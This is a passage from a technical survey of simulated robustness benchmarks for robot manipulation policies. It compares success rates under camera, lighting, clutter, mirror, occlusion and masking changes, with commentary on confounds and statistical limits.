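- Camera: the position, angle and field of view of the scene camera
- Robot: the arm's starting pose
- Instruction: a reworded, often more complicated instruction
- Light: intensity, direction, colour and shadows
- Background: the textures and materials of the table and the scene
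- Noise: distorted camera images, for example with jitter or blur
- Layout: extra objects, a moved target, or both

The models include OpenVLA and three versions of its successor, OpenVLA-OFT. One uses only the scene camera, and another was trained on all four LIBERO suites together. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Clean | Camera | Robot | Instruction | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
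|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, scene camera only | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, all suites | 97.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 83.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
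| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 39.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 |

Averaged over the ten models, moving the camera lowered the success rate by 62 percentage points, and changing the starting pose lowered it by 60. The drop was 40 points for noise, 30 each for layout and lighting, 25 for reworded instructions and 23 for new backgrounds. This ranking applies to the ranges that Fei and colleagues chose, since there is no common scale for comparing the size of a camera move with that of a background change.

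Under sensor noise the average success rate was 51%, but the models differed widely. π0 did best with 79.4%, and four others scored between 73% and 77%. OpenVLA, Nora, WorldVLA and UniVLA scored between 12% and 26%. The score combines several distortions, so it doesn't show which of them caused the failures.

A wrist camera explains part of the differences. OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% when the scene camera was moved, while the version without a wrist camera scored 16.8%. This test moves only the scene camera, so the wrist camera's view stays familiar. The version with the wrist camera also did better under noise (76.7% against 51.4%) and altered light (85.8% against 68.2%). When Fei and colleagues blacked out the scene camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. When they blacked out every camera, success fell almost to zero.

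The layout condition combines two kinds of change, adding objects and moving the target. For five of the models, including π0 and π0-FAST, extra objects lowered the success rate only slightly, but moving the target lowered it a lot, so these policies depended on the target being in its usual position.

One explanation for the modest loss from rewording is that the policies ignore their instructions. OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well on the LIBERO-Object suite with no instruction, so it could evidently infer the task from the scene. Fei and colleagues then changed both the instruction and the goal, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce in the same scene. Success dropped nearly to zero, and the policies usually went for the original object.

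### Lighting, cameras and reach

The policies in LIBERO-Plus were trained on simulated demonstrations of the same tasks. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) instead used realistic simulated scenes to test policies trained on real robot data. On 120 new tasks with ten trials each, π0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of trials, π0-FAST in 15.5% and π0 in 5.0%. Vaguer instructions reduced π0.5's success rate to 15.3%.

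The team studied individual factors using two simple tasks, putting a banana in a bowl and putting both a banana and a cube in a bowl. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Change | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light colour | 96.7 | 93.3 | 6.7 |
| Shadows | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Dim light | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Overexposure | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Background | 85 | 70 | 25 |
| Table texture | 87.5 | 60 | 22.5 |
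| Objects moved within 10 cm | 95 | 55 | 22.5 |
| Objects moved within 20 cm | 95 | 40 | 20 |
| Objects moved within 30 cm | 62.5 | 35 | 17.5 |
| Scene camera moved | 85 | 45 | 50 |
| Wrist camera moved | 60 | 25 | 10 |

Lighting made little difference to π0.5, even though its intensity varied by a factor of 500. Camera and object positions mattered more. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models are robust to lighting, but π0 scored between 0% and 7% in three of the four lighting conditions. The comparison has no result for unaltered scenes, so it can't show whether π0 scored poorly because of the lighting or because the tasks were too hard for it.

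π0.5 did equally well with objects moved within 10 cm and within 20 cm. Doubling the range quadruples the area, which would have cut a memorising policy's success to about a quarter, so π0.5 must have located the objects. Its lower score at 30 cm may partly reflect the arm's reach.

Moving the wrist camera reduced the performance of all three policies more than moving the scene camera did. This fits the LIBERO-Plus results, where policies with an undisturbed wrist camera were the most robust to a moved scene camera.

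Yang and colleagues also drew some factors from continuous ranges and estimated which values were typical of successful trials. By Bayes' rule,

p(θ | success) ∝ p(success | θ) p(θ)

where θ is, for example, the distance by which a camera has moved. If that distance has no effect, successful trials show the same mixture of distances as all trials. For the wrist camera, successes instead clustered near zero displacement. For objects, they peaked at about half a metre from the robot's base. This method can locate a limit between the levels that a tester would have picked by hand, but it needs trials across the whole range.

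### Adding one change to another

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-X*, stacked the changes. They recorded 2,520 new demonstrations of 600 tasks, trained five VLAs on them, and tested each task ten times at five levels. Each level keeps the changes from the levels before it:

1. small shifts in object position
2. larger shifts
3. new arrangements, with targets and distractors swapped and irrelevant objects added
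4. new colours, textures and sizes, look-alike objects, and some targets of unseen kinds
5. reworded instructions

In these benchmarks, the third level comes closest to randomising the order of objects. A policy that has learned, for example, to take whatever is to the left of the plate fails at this level.

| Level | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 | X-VLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2% | 43.3% | 30.1% | 29.4% | 29.0% |
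| 2 | 53.2% | 32.9% | 22.6% | 21.9% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 36.0% | 18.7% | 10.3% | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 24.1% | 13.3% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 18.0% | 9.7% | 4.1% | 5.1% | 4.2% |

Average success falls by 10 points at level 2, 13 at level 3, and only 6 and 3 at the last two levels, but success is already low by then. As a share of their success at the previous level, the models keep 75% at level 2, 57% at level 3, 68% at level 4 and 72% at level 5. Rewording therefore reduces success by about the same proportion as larger shifts in position, and the new arrangements reduce it most on either measure.

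A cumulative test measures how much a change lowers a policy's success rate when the earlier changes are already present. It doesn't measure the effect of that change alone, or show how the curve would look if the levels came in another order. Level 4 also contains two quite different problems. π0.5 succeeded in 28.9% of trials with look-alike objects but in only 7.2% with unseen kinds of object.

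The low scores at level 1 have several possible causes. The tasks are more varied than LIBERO's, and most models almost never complete tasks with three or more steps. The time limit is also strict, at 1.1 times the average time a person needed. Success rose noticeably when Wang and colleagues relaxed the limit from 1.0 to 1.1 times that average, and levelled off beyond 1.3, so slow policies lose some points because of their speed rather than the scene.

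### Clutter and collisions

Li, Eret and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPRO*, measured how policies perform when distractors obstruct the arm. The benchmark has 80 tasks for a two-armed robot in simulated offices and kitchens. In cluttered scenes, the simulator draws 6 to 15 distractors, about 70% of them tall, and places them in the space the arm sweeps through in a normal demonstration. Each policy gets 20 clean trials per task and 20 cluttered ones, two for each number of distractors.

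Besides the success rate, the team counted trials in which the robot succeeded without a collision. They defined a collision as moving a non-target object by more than 1 cm, turning one by more than 0.1 radians (about 6°), or pressing on furniture with a sustained force above 10 newtons.

| Policy | Success, clean | Success, cluttered | Collision-free success, clean | Collision-free success, cluttered |
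|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 70% | 61% | 66% | 48% |
| π0 | 60% | 47% | 56% | 33% |
| X-VLA | 50% | 40% | 47% | 28% |

Clutter lowered the success rate by 9 to 13 percentage points and the collision-free success rate by 18 to 23 points. Where collisions matter, the ordinary success rate therefore captures only about half of clutter's effect.

π0.5's collision-free success fell by 16 points when six distractors were added to an empty scene, then stayed roughly level up to fifteen. With 160 trials at each density, the intervals are about ±8 points, so the tests could have missed a slight further decline. Six objects in the arm's path may also be enough to block its usual motion.

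The training data affected these results more than the choice of policy did. All three policies had been trained on cluttered scenes. When Li and colleagues trained π0.5 only on clean scenes and tested it on 12 of the tasks, it succeeded in 71% of clean trials and 24% of cluttered ones. When they used the same number of demonstrations but recorded half of them in cluttered scenes, the rates were 78% and 50%, which narrowed the gap from 47 points to 28.

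RoboPRO also varied lighting, image quality, object appearance and wording on those 12 tasks. Rewording lowered success by 6 to 8 points, changes to objects lowered it by at most 1, and visual changes raised it by 3 or 4. Li and colleagues attribute the rise partly to chance. The visual changes were also mild, with brightness between 0.4 and 1.8 times normal, slight blur, shifts of up to five pixels and no new camera angles. Rewording was one of the least harmful changes in LIBERO-Plus but the most harmful of the three groups in RoboPRO. Such rankings don't transfer between benchmarks, because the policies, tasks and ranges of variation all differ.

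### The same trial with and without a change

In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used paired trials to find when during a task a change causes failure. They screened 16 long household tasks and kept the four on which GR00T N1.5, a VLA from NVIDIA, succeeded in at least 12 of 20 clean trials. For each task, they ran 20 starting states under one clean and 12 altered conditions, for 1,040 trials in all. Both trials in a pair used the same random seed.

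The clean success rate was 73.8%. The table gives the loss in success in percentage points.

| Change | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light at 80%, 60% or 40% of normal | 1.2 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Scene camera turned by up to 2°, 6° or 10° | 0 | 18.8 | 13.8 |
| Robot's base displaced, typically by 2, 5 or 10 cm along each axis, and turned | 7.5 | 15.0 | 26.3 |
| Blur with a radius of 1, 2 or 4 pixels | 18.8 | 51.3 | 73.8 |

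The range a test covers can determine its result, as it did with blur. GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 55% of trials or in none, depending on how strong the blur was. RoboPRO's blur, with a radius of half a pixel, was weaker than the mildest level in this test.

With 80 pairs per condition, only the large effects are statistically reliable. The effects of medium blur, strong blur and the largest displacement of the base remain significant when McNemar's test is corrected for 12 conditions. The loss was smaller at 10° of camera rotation than at 6°, but chance could easily explain that difference.

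Pairing also reveals changes that cancel out. With the camera turned by up to 2°, four successes became failures and four failures became successes, so the loss was zero although 8 of 80 outcomes had changed. Wang and colleagues interpret this as hidden sensitivity to the camera. The camera did cause these reversals, because GR00T N1.5 repeats its actions exactly when the images and the seed are the same. But a new seed alone might have reversed just as many outcomes. In Cowling's repeated physical trials, a third of the outcomes changed with no deliberate alteration. A second set of clean trials with new seeds would show whether turning the camera reverses more outcomes than changing the seed does.

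To locate failures, the team divided each task into two or three milestones that the simulator can check, such as an object reaching the sink. Progress is the number of milestones reached in order, divided by the total. Among pairs that changed from success to failure, the share that failed before the first milestone was 36% under mild blur, 59% under medium blur and 100% under strong blur.

The paper also compares mild blur with medium camera rotation, which caused the same loss of 18.8 points. Early failures made up 8 of the 22 new failures under blur (36%) and 4 of the 21 under rotation (19%), too few to establish a difference. The results also concern a single policy. Two others, SmolVLA and a version of π0, succeeded in one and two of 40 clean trials respectively, too few to measure a decline.

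### Mirrors

Most suites vary the same few factors, and a policy can pass them all yet still fail on something ordinary. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed one or two upright mirrors beside the workspace, or made the tabletop reflective. A mirror adds a convincing image of the target where there is nothing to grasp.

The researchers tested five policies on eight tasks. In each condition, they ran 15 trials per task for four of the policies and five for the other, a language-model controller based on GPT-6 Astra.

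| Policy | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 67.5% | 21.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| VPP2 | 72.5% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8% | 15.8% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7% | 15.8% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 47.5% |

An upright mirror is also an obstacle, so the team repeated the test on two policies with plain panels of the same shape. They counted the matched trials in which only the mirror version or only the panel version failed. Together with the mirror results, those counts give the success rates with plain panels:

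| Policy | Nothing added | One plain panel | One mirror | Two plain panels | Two mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 67.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% | 34.2% | 15.0% |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8% | 23.3% | 15.8% | 39.2% | 6.7% |

A single plain panel lowered scores almost as much as a single mirror. WALL-OSS lost 42 points with the panel and 46 with the mirror, and for both WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 the difference could be due to chance. Most of one mirror's effect therefore comes from the presence of an unfamiliar object at the edge of the table. With two mirrors, reflections add 19 points of loss for WALL-OSS and 33 for Awomo-0.5, too much to attribute to chance.

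The mirrored tabletop isolates the effect of reflections best because it adds no obstacle. On three grasping tasks, it cut VPP2's success rate from 97.8% to 4.4%. In almost every mirrored trial, the gripper closed and lifted without the object. On a physical arm, with ten trials for each of four tasks, a mirrored tabletop also reduced π0.5's success rate from 77.5% to 27.5% and Fast-WAM's from 60% to 10%.

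GPT-6 Astra lost an average of 11 points across the three mirror conditions (interval 2 to 20), while the other policies lost between 41 and 57. But it touched the upright mirrors in a larger share of its trials than any other policy, 55% with one mirror and 85% with two. The policies had different execution budgets, so the results are not a strict ranking.

### Random scenes and worst cases

*Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) searches for the scenes in which a policy does worst, whereas all the tests so far choose scenes without regard to the policy's performance. In LIBERO, it varies the orientation of important objects, a spotlight's position, radius and brightness, and the position of an ordinary picture, such as a barcode, on the tabletop.

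The search uses an evolution strategy called CMA-ES, which needs no access to the policy's internal workings:

1. Start with a broad normal distribution over the settings, such as three rotation angles.
2. Draw ten settings from it and run the policy in each.
3. Score each setting by the damage it does.
4. Move the distribution towards the most damaging settings and adjust its shape.
5. Repeat for up to 50 rounds, or stop when the damage no longer grows.

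The score for a setting is

−Σᵢ cos(Aᵢ clean, Aᵢ perturbed) + λ × failure

The first term grows as the robot's motions differ more from those in the clean scene. A different motion can still complete the task, so this term would be misleading on its own. The second term therefore adds a large bonus λ when the trial fails. The first term is still useful because it can guide the search before any trial has failed.

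The table gives average success rates over the four LIBERO suites, with random settings and with the settings that the search found.

| Policy | Clean | Rotation, random | Rotation, search | Light, random | Light, search | Picture, random | Picture, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 44% | 17% | 62% | 37% | 67% | 29% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 58% | 32% | 74% | 52% | 79% | 44% |
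| UniVLA | 92.7% | 50.5% | 12% | 87.5% | 65.5% | 85.7% | 36.2% |
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 65% | 14% | 95% | 88% | 88% | 54% |

For each factor, the random-settings column estimates the average J(π, D) over the range, and the search column estimates performance in the worst region the search found. The search result is an upper limit on true worst-case performance, because a longer search might find a region where the policy does worse. The search doesn't estimate how often a robot would meet such scenes.

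The two results limit how large that region can be. On the LIBERO-Spatial tasks, π0.5 failed in 18% of trials with random orientations and 98% of trials with orientations found by the search. If every orientation in the bad region causes failure 98% of the time, the region can cover at most 0.18/0.98, or about 18%, of the range. When the researchers widened the harmful distribution to ten times its original width, the failure rate fell to 18%.

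The worst lighting the search found lowered π0.5's score by only 8 points, which agrees with the RoboLab results. Because the search was looking for conditions that make the policy fail, this small drop is strong evidence of robustness to lighting within the permitted range, which excluded extreme over- and underexposure.

The rotation results are harder to interpret. The search could turn objects to any orientation, and a cup on its side needs a different grasp from an upright one. Some failures may therefore occur because the task became much harder for any policy, rather than because of faulty perception. The search also finds different scenes for each policy, so two policies' worst cases are not results on the same test.

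Training π0.5 on the harmful scenes lowered its worst-case failure rate from 86% to 57% for rotation and from 46% to 24% for the picture. Its failure rate on clean scenes rose only from 4% to 5%.

### Language-model controllers in changing scenes

The large losses above occurred mostly in policies that learned motions from a narrow set of demonstrations. Language-model controllers behave differently. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation*, tested three of them on the 50 two-armed tasks of RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark with a clean setting and a randomised one that varies textures, lighting, table height and distractors.

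Each controller starts with one demonstration of a task, practises in clean simulated scenes and writes text notes on what it learns. The team then freezes the notes and runs ten trials per task in each setting. The trained policies in the comparison learned from 50 clean demonstrations per task and no randomised ones.

| Policy | Type | Clean | Randomised | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
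| GPT-6.1-Sol | Language-model controller | 83.6% | 83.2% | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Language-model controller | 79.8% | 76.0% | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Language-model controller | 77.8% | 78.4% | −0.6 |
| π0.5 | VLA | 70.7% | 46.0% | 24.7 |
| 4D-WAM | WAM | 81.5% | 41.8% | 39.7 |
| Fast-WAM | WAM | 77.8% | 1.9% | 75.9 |

Each controller's loss is uncertain by about 5 points, so all three results are consistent with no loss. π0.5 lost between 18.7 and 31.8 points depending on the task category, whereas no controller's success changed by more than 8 points in any category.

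Fang and colleagues attribute the robustness to the written notes, which describe object roles and relative positions instead of appearances, but their own ablation suggests the notes aren't needed for it. On ten of the tasks, GPT-6.1-Sol succeeded in 68% of trials in both settings when its memory held only the instruction. Adding the demonstration and practice raised its success rate. The robustness more likely comes from how the system finds objects. It starts from depth images, which new textures and lighting barely affect, and then identifies each object with pretrained vision models. The controllers also use ready-made tools for grasping and placing, so the comparison is between whole systems and not just models.

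The gap would probably be smaller if the trained policies' training had included varied scenes, as π0.5's did in RoboPRO. The controllers' robustness also takes a lot of computation. GPT-6.1-Sol made about 55 model calls and used 2.3 million tokens per trial.

AA-Robotics-Sim, a simulated humanoid benchmark from Artificial Analysis, is a harder test for these models. It has ten tasks, each with ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of the 100 trials, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. The benchmark has no fixed scene for comparison, so these scores measure how often the models succeed in new scenes, but not how much varying the scene reduces their success.

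The results depended much more on the task than on the scene. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all ten scenes of the toy piano, abacus and conveyor tasks. The piano task comes close to a test of step order, because each scene has a different melody and the robot must press the keys in the right sequence. All the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 trials, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

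## Simulated tests that hide part of the scene

Most of the scene changes in the previous section left the target in view. When testers hide the target, the abilities a policy needs depend on how they hide it.

| Method | What the testers do | What can lead to success |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel mask | Paint over a chosen object in the camera image | Another camera, an earlier image, or a memorised position |
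| Physical obstacle | Put an object between the camera and the target | Locating the target from the visible part or from another camera, and avoiding the obstacle |
| Memory or search task | Arrange the task so that the current image does not contain the answer | Keeping an earlier observation, or moving a camera until the target appears |

A pixel mask is an observation fault, and a physical obstacle is a scene variation.

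### Masks, missing cameras and misleading images

*LIBERO-VPro* tests three VLAs (OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5) and three WAMs (Fast-WAM, LingBot-VA and LaWAM) on the 40 standard LIBERO tasks. All six policies learned from the ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. The benchmark has 96 settings in 12 categories and runs ten trials of each task in each setting, about 196,000 trials in total. The table gives success rates in per cent for the 11 categories that apply to every policy.

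| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 | Fast-WAM | LingBot-VA | LaWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.0 | 92.5 | 97.2 | 98.8 | 97.0 | 98.5 |
| Target masked | 91.3 | 81.0 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 84.7 | 93.4 |
| Destination masked | 54.3 | 87.5 | 95.7 | 95.1 | 96.8 | 91.1 |
| Gripper or contact area masked | 16.2 | 71.6 | 47.5 | 69.4 | 70.4 | 69.1 |
| Black or noisy images for part of the trial | 76.4 | 70.9 | 82.8 | 81.3 | 67.9 | 86.0 |
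| One camera removed | 29.3 | 28.2 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 21.0 | 18.0 |
| One camera stale | 24.0 | 27.0 | 20.5 | 17.0 | 34.5 | 16.6 |
| Cameras contradict each other | 54.5 | 51.5 | 59.2 | 63.6 | 70.1 | 58.4 |
| Distractors | 65.1 | 61.3 | 70.9 | 69.5 | 69.8 | 69.5 |
| Different starting state | 39.4 | 37.1 | 45.5 | 43.6 | 45.5 | 41.4 |
| Ambiguous appearance | 88.2 | 70.7 | 85.8 | 94.7 | 93.3 | 91.3 |
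| Deformed target | 81.7 | 79.3 | 85.4 | 88.2 | 86.4 | 87.8 |

The target masks covered 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the object, on four schedules that hid or revealed it at different times, for example around the grasp. They lowered the policies' scores by only 4 to 12 percentage points. Masking the destination lowered five policies' scores by at most 7 points, but OpenVLA-OFT's score fell by 43.

Masks near the gripper did far more damage, causing drops of between 21 and 81 points. They covered the gripper itself, the area where it touches the object, or the area where the object will be put down. Masking the gripper was the most harmful of the three for all six policies. The researchers conclude that the policies depend on seeing the gripper in relation to the object. Unfamiliarity may also contribute, because the gripper is probably visible in most training images, whereas the arm often covers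 the target in normal demonstrations.

The testers removed a camera by supplying only the other camera's view, or by replacing the missing view with a constant image or a copy of the other camera's image. In the stale conditions, one camera's images were delayed by one of three fixed amounts, frozen, or replaced with a replay of old images, while the other camera stayed current. The table shows the two cameras separately, again in per cent.

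| Policy | Scene camera stale | Wrist camera stale | Scene camera only | Wrist camera only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 37.2 | 10.9 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
| π0 | 32.9 | 21.2 | 7.6 | 48.8 |
| π0.5 | 21.4 | 19.7 | 2.2 | 43.3 |
| Fast-WAM | 21.7 | 12.4 | 0.6 | 19.7 |
| LingBot-VA | 55.8 | 13.3 | 1.4 | 40.6 |
| LaWAM | 10.0 | 23.3 | 35.0 | 0.9 |

Five of the six policies depended more on the wrist camera, and LaWAM depended more on the scene camera. The three VLAs performed worse with an out-of-date scene image than with no scene image.

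In LIBERO-Plus, a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained with only the scene camera succeeded in 95.3% of clean trials. The version trained with both cameras succeeded in 15.3% of trials when it lost its wrist camera. The scene image evidently contained enough information for these tasks, so the losses from removing a camera don't show that the tasks need both.

For the contradictory views, the researchers altered one camera's image so that it conflicted with the other's. π0.5 succeeded in 79% of trials when the two images showed different numbers of objects and in 74% when they showed an object in different states. It succeeded less often when only one image showed an object (57%) or when the images showed it in different places in the scene (53%). A policy can succeed without resolving which number of objects is correct if both images show the target in the same place.

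Black or noisy images for part of a trial lowered scores by 12 to 29 points. They did little harm during the grasp and more while the arm was reaching, carrying the object or about to put it down.

The policies failed more often when the starting state changed than when it was only hard to see. π0.5 succeeded in 65% of trials when the researchers changed whether a container was open, and in 30% when they changed an object's pose. When they only made the state look ambiguous, for example by showing a bowl as both upright and inverted, the rates were 97% and 84%. The usual motion still works when only the image is ambiguous, but a closed container requires an extra step.

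The twelfth category applies only to LingBot-VA, because only this policy of the six generates future camera images while it works. LingBot-VA received one real image at the start and then only its own predictions. Its success rate fell from 97.0% to 53.8% overall, and from 98% to 22% on the long tasks of LIBERO-Long, where errors have more time to accumulate.

### When a high score is a warning

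To find out whether a policy passes a masking test by relying on a memorised position, testers can compare two conditions:

| What guides the arm | Target masked in its usual place | Target visible but moved |
|---|---|---|
| A memorised position | Succeeds | Fails |
| The current image of the target | Fails | Succeeds |
| Another camera that shows the target | Succeeds | Succeeds |

π0.5 succeeded in 93% of trials with the target masked, but in only 22% with a distractor in the target's usual place. LaWAM scored 15% in that condition, LingBot-VA 8%, Fast-WAM 5% and OpenVLA-OFT 4%. The gripper also touched only the distractor much more often than it did with look-alike distractors. This pattern fits a memorised position, and π0.5 and LaWAM succeeded in at most one of ten physical trials per task with the same arrangement.

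The comparison is imperfect because the masking scores average over partial masks and over schedules that show the target for part of the trial. The other condition also adds a competing object as well as moving the target. The results are strong evidence that the policies rely on position, but they don't prove that the policies ignore the target's image altogether.

A stricter test would move the target at random and mask it in every camera for the whole trial. With the 5 cm tolerance and 20 cm circle from the previous section's example, the best possible success rate is about 6%. If a policy scored 90%, either the mask would be leaking information or the positions would not be random.

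For the same reason, OpenVLA-OFT's low score with the destination masked is not necessarily a weakness. The policy may use the image of the destination more than the others do, which would help if the destination moved. To find out, testers would have to move the destination while leaving it visible.

### Obstacles in front of the target

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Occ*, hid objects physically. They placed an extra object on the line between the scene camera and the target, the destination, or both. They measured severity as the share of the target's visible area that the obstacle hides:

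S = (A_full − A_visible) / A_full

They rejected scenes in which the obstacle hid too little, made the target almost invisible or collided with something at the start. They also replayed the original demonstration and kept a scene only if the replay succeeded. This left 2,000 scenes, 500 for each of the four suites.

The replay check ensures that the task is still possible, but it also removes scenes that require a new path. A policy could therefore pass by repeating the demonstrated motion, so the test measures the effect of a blocked view more than the ability to avoid obstacles.

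The table gives success rates in per cent with only the scene camera. VIM is the team's own policy.

| Policy | Clean | All obstacles | Target hidden | Destination hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 92.7 | 40.7 | 28.9 | 67.5 | 13.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.8 | 48.0 | 35.2 | 77.9 | 16.6 |
| π0 | 89.3 | 49.3 | 40.8 | 70.8 | 25.1 |
| π0.5 | 90.0 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 67.9 | 9.7 |
| UniVLA | 88.3 | 57.1 | 47.8 | 81.9 | 28.0 |
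| VIM | 90.8 | 65.1 | 54.7 | 91.3 | 35.4 |

Hiding the target hurt performance more than hiding the destination. Li and colleagues point out that grasping an object requires an accurate position, while placing it often tolerates some error. The groups may also contain different mixes of tasks.

The losses are much larger than those from the target masks in *LIBERO-VPro*, and the missing wrist camera is a likely reason. A wrist camera raised success by only 2 to 8 points on the ordinary LIBERO tasks, but by 22 to 46 points in the scenes with obstacles. Consistent with this explanation, *AWAM* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later reported 70.0% for π0 on the same benchmark, apparently with both cameras, compared with 49.3% here. Scores on this benchmark are therefore comparable only when the cameras match.

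An obstacle also puts an unfamiliar object near the target, which can itself lower success, as the plain panels did in the mirror tests. A useful control would put the same obstacle where it hides nothing. Success generally fell further as the obstacles hid more, which suggests that the blocked view matters too. However, the severity levels are relative to each suite. "Light" means the least hidden quarter of a suite, which includes cases up to 60% hidden in LIBERO-Spatial but only up to 37% in LIBERO-Goal.

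VIM first generates the image that a wrist camera might show, then chooses its motions using both the real and the generated image. It beat UniVLA, the model it builds on, by 8 points. But the generated image v̂ depends only on the scene image o and the instruction l, so it cannot add information about the hidden state s:

p(s | o, l, v̂) = p(s | o, l)

Its benefit must come from better use of the visible evidence and of typical layouts learned in training. A real wrist image does add information, and VIM's success rate rose to 74.0% when it was given one.

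AWAM, Geng and colleagues' policy, predicts a path for an imaginary camera and generates the views along it once, before the robot moves. It scored 75.9%, against 74.0% for VIM with the real wrist image. With 2,000 trials each, this gap could be due to chance if the trials are independent (p = 0.17). On the long tasks, AWAM scored 41.0%, below Fast-WAM's 44.2%. AWAM's stored views show the scene at the start and become outdated as objects move.

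### Missing information or an unfamiliar view

When an object blocks its view, a policy may fail either because it lacks information or because it was never trained on such scenes. *Learning to See and Act* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces RLBench-OG, a benchmark that helps separate these two causes. It has ten tasks in which an added object or a rotated target blocks the front view. The team tested each policy after training it on blocked scenes and after training it only on ordinary ones. Each result averages three runs of 25 trials per task.

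| Policy | Trained on blocked scenes | Trained on ordinary scenes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 27.4% | 23.4% | 4.0 points |
| ARP | 73.0% | 52.6% | 20.4 points |
| RVT-2 | 72.8% | 46.9% | 25.9 points |
| TVVE | 75.0% | 58.0% | 17.0 points |

Both columns come from tests in blocked scenes, so the difference between them measures the effect of unfamiliarity with such scenes. It was 17 to 26 points for the three stronger policies. In other benchmarks, much of this difference might be attributed to missing information. After training on blocked scenes, these policies still failed in 25% to 27% of trials, and some of those failures came from tasks that are hard even with a clear view.

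TVVE, the team's own policy, combines the images from its depth cameras into a 3D point cloud and renders new views from angles that suit the task. It can make better use of the surfaces the cameras have captured, but it cannot show any others. AWAM, which fills such gaps with generated content, scored 76.5% after training on blocked scenes, only 1.5 points above TVVE. Each result varied by about 1 point between runs.

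### Clutter that happens to hide the target

In ordinary clutter, nobody places an object to block a particular view. Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025), in *Distracted Robot*, generated 6,000 scenes in SIMPLER, a simulator with backgrounds made from real scenes. They added between 1 and 12 distractors at random, left some space around the target and discarded scenes that hid more than half of it. Three VLAs attempted all six tasks:

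| Policy | Original scenes | Cluttered scenes | Cluttered, no contact with a distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 71.1% | 47.0% | 9.3% |
| CogACT | 74.3% | 48.0% | 10.2% |
| SpatialVLA | 58.7% | 24.0% | 8.4% |

Rasouli and colleagues counted every contact and found that most successes in clutter involved touching a distractor. RoboPRO reported much higher collision-free success, but it did not count light contacts.

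Success fell steeply until clutter hid about 20% of the target, then levelled off for every policy except SpatialVLA, which fell to zero in the scenes where the target was most hidden. Success also stopped falling once there were about five distractors. RoboPRO found a similar plateau after six.

The paper also divides success between scenes with and without a partly hidden target. For π0, the figures are 12.4% with one and 34.6% without. These add up to its total of 47.0%, so they are shares of all trials, not success rates within each group. The lower figure may only mean that fewer scenes had a partly hidden target.

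The policies often succeeded in different scenes, and at least one of the three succeeded in about 67% of all scenes. If their successes had been independent, the figure would have been 1 − 0.53 × 0.52 × 0.76 = 79%, so some scenes were hard for all three. Chance must also explain part of the difference in where they succeeded.

### Moving a camera to see again

A robot that can move its camera can collect the missing information. *Observe Then Act* (2024) used eight simulated tasks chosen so that no single fixed or wrist camera had a consistently clear view across all of them, so the need to look around came from the tasks themselves. *Recovering the View* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead blocked the view during the task to test whether a policy could recover.

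Their benchmark, BAVO-Bench, has five tasks for a robot with two working arms and a third arm that holds the only camera. The simulator puts a thin box in front of the camera that leaves at most two pixels of the target visible. The box stays there until the next interruption, so the policy has to move the camera to see past it. The team tested three conditions:

- Clean: no box
- Expected stages: a box at the start and at two fixed stages of the task
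- Random times: a box at the start and up to six more at random times

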